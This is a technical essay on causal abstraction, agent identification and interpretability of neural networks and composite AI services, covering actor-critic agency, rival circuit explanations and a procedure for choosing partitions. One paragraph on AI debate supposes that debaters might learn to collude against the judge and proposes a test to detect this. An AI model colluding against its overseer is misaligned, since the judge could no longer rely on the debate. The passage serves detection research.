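Mechanised models were developed partly to identify agents. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. The mouse is an agent on this definition, but a thermostat isn't, because it would behave as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have designed it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. For the same reason, a trained policy with frozen weights generally doesn't count as an agent, but the process that trained it does.

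On this definition, an actor-critic algorithm contains two agents, a critic that predicts rewards and an actor that follows the critic's ratings. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the pair could also be described as a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this description is a strong mechanised abstraction.

In their version, the action is 0 or 1 and leads to one of two states, also called 0 and 1. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action a leads to state 1, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states. The critic rates action a at its expected reward:

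$$Q(a) = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1$$

For example, suppose that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 leads to it with probability 0.7. The reward probabilities are 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The critic's ratings are then 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, and the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities and lets the algorithm adapt, the ratings become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor chooses action 0. A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same choices, whatever the probabilities. The high-level model can therefore leave out the critic and keep only the action, the state and the reward.

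In the detailed model, the actor doesn't respond to the reward directly. If we swap the reward probabilities but hold the critic's ratings at 0.26 and 0.66, the actor still chooses action 1.

The choice of level affects conclusions about safety. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram that treats the critic as the system's only agent. A standard analysis of this diagram wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. Modeling the pair as a single agent correctly shows both incentives.

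### When a group can't be an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out some collective agents. They call a variable's mechanism independent if it stays the same however the other mechanisms change. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour, given its inputs, changes in response to some change in the other mechanisms. Let S be a variable in a high-level model that is a strong mechanised abstraction. If all the low-level mechanisms in S's block are independent, and the translation of S's direct causes loses no information, then S is not a non-trivial agent.

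If no mechanism in the block ever adapts, the block responds to its inputs in the same way under all circumstances. Since the translation preserves the inputs, S also responds to them in the same way under all circumstances.

Translating a mechanism into a high-level model can make it appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose a routing service always sends invoices to the finance team and complaints to the support team, but a high-level model represents both as "customer message". If the share of complaints rises from 20% to 80%, the service sends far more messages to support, and in the high-level model its policy seems to have changed. The service still follows the same rule, but the high-level model does not distinguish between the inputs that the rule treats differently.

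The result seems to cover a composite of frozen models with fixed instructions, as long as the high-level description keeps their inputs distinct. But many AI services read notes from earlier runs, and these change how they behave. The result applies to such a service if we count the notes as an input to a fixed function, but not if we count them as part of the function, which then changes with the notes. Anyone who uses the result to reassure people about a product should say how they counted its notes.

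The definition of a non-trivial agent is also very broad. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any variable is an agent relative to a goal that all outcomes satisfy equally, since every response is then as good as any other. In the connected model of the two judges, a change to the first judge's function is copied to the second, so the second judge's behaviour changes in response to another mechanism. The definition therefore counts the second judge as a non-trivial agent with a goal that is always satisfied, merely because both calls use the same weights. To make an interesting claim about agency, one has to name a specific goal and check that the system's responses serve it.

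### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues make such a check in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen of country c has the utility

$$U = a\,q_c - b\,q_c^2 - d\,Q^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The high-level model replaces all the citizens of a country with one agent that has a utility of the same form.

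The researchers then lowered a for individual citizens, as a tax on pollution might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into a change in the country's, and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that occur without intervention. The table gives the average error, summed over the five countries.

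| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the first rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. The citizens' utilities add up to a utility of the same form, so each country is exactly an agent of the proposed kind. The remaining error comes from the learned translation. The result for the median vote is more informative because nothing guarantees in advance that a single agent will fit.

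Under the last rule, each country lets a randomly chosen citizen decide. Each decision follows one person's preferences, but that person can change from one decision to the next. A model that gives the country a single set of preferences can't predict which citizen will be drawn, so its failure doesn't mean that nobody in the country was pursuing a goal.

### One agent or one mechanism

In the simulation, the researchers could change one citizen's preferences without changing anyone else's, even though each country behaved much like a single agent under two of the voting rules. An engineer can therefore sometimes modify one part of a collective agent separately from the others. In an actor-critic algorithm, an engineer can likewise replace the critic. If the new critic reverses its ratings, an actor that is still learning will start to choose the worse action. The single-agent model doesn't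 predict this, because it has no variable for the critic and covers only changes to the action, the state and the reward. Once training has stopped, replacing the critic no longer affects the actor's policy.

Two agents with the same goal don't always act as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and share a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Each makes the best choice given what the other does. They can get stuck at 0, because either would lose by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for each, so the single-agent model fails. The model succeeds if each agent correctly assumes that the other will adapt to its choice.

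Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their framework to study AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. The method depends on the debaters being real opponents. Running them on separate weights would stop a single update from changing both, but they could still learn to cooperate against the judge. To detect this, a tester could change what the judge rewards, let the debaters adapt, and check whether a model with one shared goal predicts their new behaviour better than a model with two opposing goals.

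## Choosing the level at which services count as separate

An engineer cannot find out how many separate mechanisms a composite system has by testing every plausible description and keeping the ones that pass, because far too many would pass. Some descriptions pass for every system, and others pass for the same system even though they give conflicting locations for its parts.

### Descriptions that always pass

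The neuron-by-neuron model always passes because each variable forms its own block and keeps its own values, so the two sides of the consistency equation are identical. At the other extreme, the model with only an input and an output passes for every deterministic system without loops. Such a system produces exactly one output for each input, and the model's one function is that mapping. If everything in between goes into the leftover block, a tester can only set the input or the output, and the model predicts both results correctly.

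Geiger and colleagues point out that purely behavioural methods of explaining AI models amount to fitting this input–output model. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a complicated model's outputs near a chosen input, so it gives the same explanation for any two systems that behave alike. It therefore couldn't distinguish the composite of two judges and a comparing service from the impostor, whose second service works out the whole answer alone.

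Abstractions also compose. If a model of the services correctly simplifies the neurons, then any correct simplification of that model is also correct about the neurons. But a coarse model can pass the test even when a finer one fails.

In the equality task, a coarse model can fail to distinguish the two-judge composite from the impostor. Suppose we merge the two judging services into one front end with a single four-valued variable that records whether each pair is equal. In the composite, the messages encode this value directly. In the impostor, the first message encodes whether the first pair is equal, and the second encodes whether the other pair has the same status, so together they still determine the value. If we copy both messages from another run, both systems give the answer that the merged model predicts.

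| High-level model | IIA, two-judge composite | IIA, impostor |
|---|---|---|
| one service that gives the answer | 1 | 1 |
| a front end that judges both pairs, then a comparing service | 1 | 1 |
| two separate judges, then a comparing service | 1 | 5/9 |

### Counting the blocks of the finest model that passes

A natural rule is to count the blocks in the finest high-level model that passes. Under this rule, the two-judge composite in the table has three services and the impostor has two. This seems sensible, since no message in the impostor carries the judgement about the second pair by itself.

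However, the rule gives this answer only because the table considers nothing smaller than a whole message. Without that restriction, the neuron-by-neuron model would rank first for every system. Even a single message can be split further. A service that replies on a scale from 1 to 6 sends, in effect, two variables: whether the number is odd, and whether it belongs to the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6. A scale from 1 to 5 can't be split this way because 5 is prime. By the rule, the six-point service would contain two mechanisms and the five-point service only one.

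The table also fixes in advance what each message is supposed to mean. Without this requirement, the impostor has three blocks too, because a three-service model in which the second message is the final answer also passes. The rule thus returns two if the engineer asks whether the system keeps the two judgements apart and three if the question is how many parts someone could replace, and both questions are reasonable.

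Fixing the number of variables doesn't guarantee a single finest model either.

### Two bits, two descriptions

Suppose a system stores two bits, a and b. The first is a copy of the input x₁, the second is a copy of the input x₂, and the output y is b. We can also describe the stored state by a and a new bit c, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they are the same. In symbols, c = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ is "exclusive or" (XOR). Since b = a ⊕ c, no information is lost. The two descriptions are:

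$$a = x_1, \quad b = x_2, \quad y = b$$

$$a = x_1, \quad c = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad y = a \oplus c$$

Each is a bijective translation of the other, so both are exact, and every swap matches under both. But *a* has a different effect in each. The table shows what happens when the inputs are 0 and 1 and someone sets *a* to 1.

| Intervention | a | b | c | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
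| set a to 1 and hold b fixed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| set a to 1 and hold c fixed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, summarise Woodward's definition of a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all the other variables stay fixed. In the first description, "all the other variables" includes b, and a has no effect on the output. In the second, it includes c, and a is a direct cause. The definition gives a clear answer only after someone has chosen the variables.

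Suppose two services in a customer support system produce these bits. One checks whether the customer is a subscriber (a), the other checks whether the message is urgent (b), and the system alerts a manager if the message is urgent. Under the first description, the alert doesn't depend on the subscriber check. Under the second, it depends on the subscriber check and on whether the two checks give different results (c). The descriptions make the same prediction about every operation on the real system, but they differ on which operations count as changing only one thing. If an engineer overwrites the subscriber check and leaves the urgency check alone, both predict that the alert stays the same. This changes only a in the first description, while in the second it changes both a and c, and the two effects cancel.

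Geiger and colleagues' formal definition of modularity does not settle this. They define modular features as any variables that an invertible recoding can produce and that meet two conditions. Interventions on two different variables must have the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must erase the first. The pair a and b and the pair a and c both qualify. For example, setting a to 1 and c to 0 leaves b at 1 whichever comes first.

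### How many descriptions fit a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how common such ties are by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two inputs. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

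They searched in two directions. In the first search, they deleted neurons and connections from the network and kept each remaining part that still computed XOR perfectly on its own. They found 85 of these parts, called circuits. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

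The second search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%. It found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. The interchange test therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. None of the networks had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

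These counts need some care because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Many of the circuits presumably differ by only a connection or two. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. An explanation that must account for more behaviour has more chances to be wrong, so a tester can rule out some rivals by checking several of a system's outputs instead of one. A larger network trained to distinguish images of 0s and 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its final layers, but those layers were no wider than in the XOR network.

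In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions. One question about *The Lion King*, for example, has the answer Scar but requires first identifying the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, here Simba, to the correct one.

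Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident of its original answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative.

When two subsets can each do the same job, both exist in the model, and a complete description could mention both. Finding one doesn't rule out the other, unlike with the two rival accounts of a and b, so it would be a mistake to call either subset the only mechanism.

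Researchers also cannot assume that different circuits for the same behaviour are equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, and that the evidence for a circuit can change when researchers make different defensible choices of analysis.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Several explanations of a network may likewise be acceptable if each one predicts its behaviour and helps people control it. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the output, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which service to retest after an update, because two explanations can identify different services.

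### What could break a tie

When two descriptions fit equally well, we don't always have to choose between them. Millière and Buckner note that neuroscientists look for mechanisms of protein synthesis, neural firing and memory in the same brain. Similarly, a description by neurons and a description by services can both be right, and an actor-critic pair can be two agents at one level and one at another. The descriptions with b and with c are harder to reconcile, because they are equally detailed but conflict on what a does.

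Physical boundaries would be a reason to choose b over c. If separate services produce a and b, an engineer can change a with one edit, while changing a and holding c fixed takes two coordinated edits. Logs, access rights and suppliers' contracts usually follow the same boundaries. The recoding that makes the impostor look like two judges requires even stranger operations. Geiger, Harding and Icard show for an equivalent circuit that setting the first judgement alone means fixing the first service's message and giving the second service a new function that reads only the last two objects, which it would be odd to call an intervention on one service.

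But physical boundaries can be arbitrary. If one service sent both bits in the same message, the choice between sending the pair a and b and sending the pair a and c would be a matter of file format. A programmer can combine two services into one program without changing any output, and two services with separate names may share weights. Within a neural network, the physical units are neurons, and a single neuron often helps represent several things. Geiger and colleagues therefore don't build any fixed unit into their theory, and treat each proposed division as a hypothesis to test.

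Another option is to prefer the causal graph with fewer arrows, because an edit usually affects fewer other parts and leaves less to retest. The description with b has three arrows and the one with c has five. The description with c also requires a coincidence, since x₁ influences the output through both a and c and the two influences always cancel exactly.

This criterion, though, picks the wrong description of the impostor. The impostor's first message depends on two of the four objects, its second message depends on all four, and the answer depends only on the second message, which makes seven arrows. In the recoded version, each judgement depends on two objects and the answer depends on both judgements, which makes six. Counting arrows therefore favours describing the impostor as two separate judges, although neither of its services judges the second pair alone. The criterion also can't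 choose between levels, because the input–output model needs only one arrow and would always be selected. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account.

A preference for simpler translations between the system and the model is easier to justify. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, so some limit is necessary. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions, so a compact algorithm may better predict what a system will do with new inputs.

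They also consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input. An algorithm that includes the exception fits the network perfectly, but the simpler one may explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the odd result as an error and corrects it. The same applies to a judging service that always misjudges one pair of shapes. An exact description would treat the mistake as part of the service's role rather than as a bug for the engineer to fix.

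However, whether a translation is simple depends on which variables the system stores. If it had stored a and c, then b would be the variable that needs an XOR. It is also unclear how simple a map should be. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear maps after seeing their results, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have been supplying part of the solution. The researchers recommend deciding how simple the map should be case by case.

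The philosophers Yablo and Woodward suggest matching the detail of a cause to its effect, which they call proportionality, as in the example of the bird that pecks at anything red. In the two-bit system, the output changes exactly when b changes, so b is proportional to it, while neither a nor c alone determines the output. By this standard, a neuron-by-neuron description is a poor answer to most questions about services because it distinguishes millions of states that make no difference to what the next service does.

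But proportionality depends on which effect we want to explain. If the support system also kept a log of the cases where its two checks disagreed, c would be the proportional cause of each entry. In the equality task, the answer depends only on whether the two pairs have the same status, so its most proportional cause is a single yes-or-no variable that already contains the answer. If we apply the criterion only to the final output, we end up with a trivial model again.

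Engineers who have to update, test or remove services should usually give priority to physical boundaries, because their edits will follow those boundaries. Physical boundaries matter less to a researcher who wants to know how one network will handle new inputs, and who has more reason to look for a simple description that generalises.

### Services that call each other repeatedly

Many composite systems run in rounds. A writing service drafts an answer, a critic comments, the writer revises, and so on. If each call has its own variable, three rounds give six variables, each of which depends only on earlier ones:

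$$W_1 \to C_1 \to W_2 \to C_2 \to W_3 \to C_3$$

If the writer keeps notes between rounds, the model also needs an arrow from each of the writer's drafts to the next. If we instead give each service one variable whose value is its whole history, the model has two variables in a loop, because the writer's history depends on the critic's and the critic's depends on the writer's.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until nothing changes. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3 after one pass and 1, 2, 3 after another. The detailed model has a separate variable for every position on every pass, and it has no loops. Merging each position's variables across all passes creates loops between the positions, because their histories depend on one another. Keeping only the final value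 at each position gives a model that turns an unsorted list into a sorted one.

This works because sorting always settles, but a conversation between two services may not. Suppose the writer produces a long answer if the critic asks for more detail, and a short one otherwise. If the critic asks for more detail whenever the answer is short, the writer will alternate between short and long answers. The model with one variable per service has no solution, since neither length is consistent with the critic's response to it. If the critic instead asks for more detail whenever the answer is long, there are two solutions, and the model doesn't determine which one the system will reach. If the model instead has a variable for each call, the first draft determines everything that follows in both cases.

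The choice of level also determines which interventions can test the model. Replacing only the critic's second comment is an intervention in the six-variable model, but it sets only part of a block in the loop model, which therefore doesn't predict its effect. To test the loop model, the tester has to replace the critic's comments in every round.

The six calls are separate steps, since a tester can overwrite any one of them, but they may use only two functions. An update to the critic changes all three of its steps. An engineer who wants to know which round introduced an error needs the six-variable model. For replacing the critic, either that model or a two-variable one will work, provided the exchange reaches a stable result.

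### Comparing rival partitions

No criterion gives the right level for every purpose, so testers should make their choices before they see any results. Otherwise, they can usually find some description that passes the test. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. **State the decision.** An example is whether a company can replace its search tool and still rely on last month's tests of the writer.
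2. **Draw the boundaries.** Assign every message, file and store of notes to a service. Write down what each message should mean and which services may influence which others.
3. **List the interventions.** Include the messages to swap, alone and together, and the updates that the company expects to make.
4. **Choose the inputs.** Add requests in which signals that normally agree come apart.
5. **Set the cutoff.** Replay unchanged runs first to find out how often the system agrees with itself.
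6. **Test the rival partitions.** Compare them on swaps that they all cover, and report separately the swaps that only the finer ones cover.

The result can depend on the kind of intervention used in the third step. Yavuz had a small model choose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other questions about capitals also changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly constant across questions. Zeroing alone would have suggested that these neurons held something important about each question.

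The sixth step guards against rewarding a coarse partition for leaving its interior untested.

This invented case applies the procedure to the composite of a planner, a search tool and a writer. The company wants to replace the search tool. Its engineers believe the planner influences the writer only through the passages the tool finds. The planner also keeps notes, which the engineers assign to the planner's block. When they replay runs without changing anything, they get the same answer 96% of the time, and they set the cutoff at 90%.

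They then swap the planner's whole block while holding the passages fixed. Their description has three services and no direct arrow from planner to writer, so the answer should stay the same. It changes in 40% of these swaps because the writer reads the planner's notes, so the description fails.

Three other descriptions pass. One merges the planner with the search tool, another merges the search tool with the writer, and the third keeps all three services separate but adds the missing arrow. The two merged descriptions have two blocks each, and neither is a finer version of the other. The description with the added arrow is finer than both, but the engineers thought of it only after seeing the failures, so they should check it on new requests.

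Merging the search tool with the writer doesn't help with the decision about the tool, because replacing the tool would then change the merged block, and last month's tests would no longer apply to it. If the description with the added arrow holds up, the company can keep the writer's test results as long as those tests included the planner's notes. If they didn't, the company should rerun them with real notes and with passages from the new tool.
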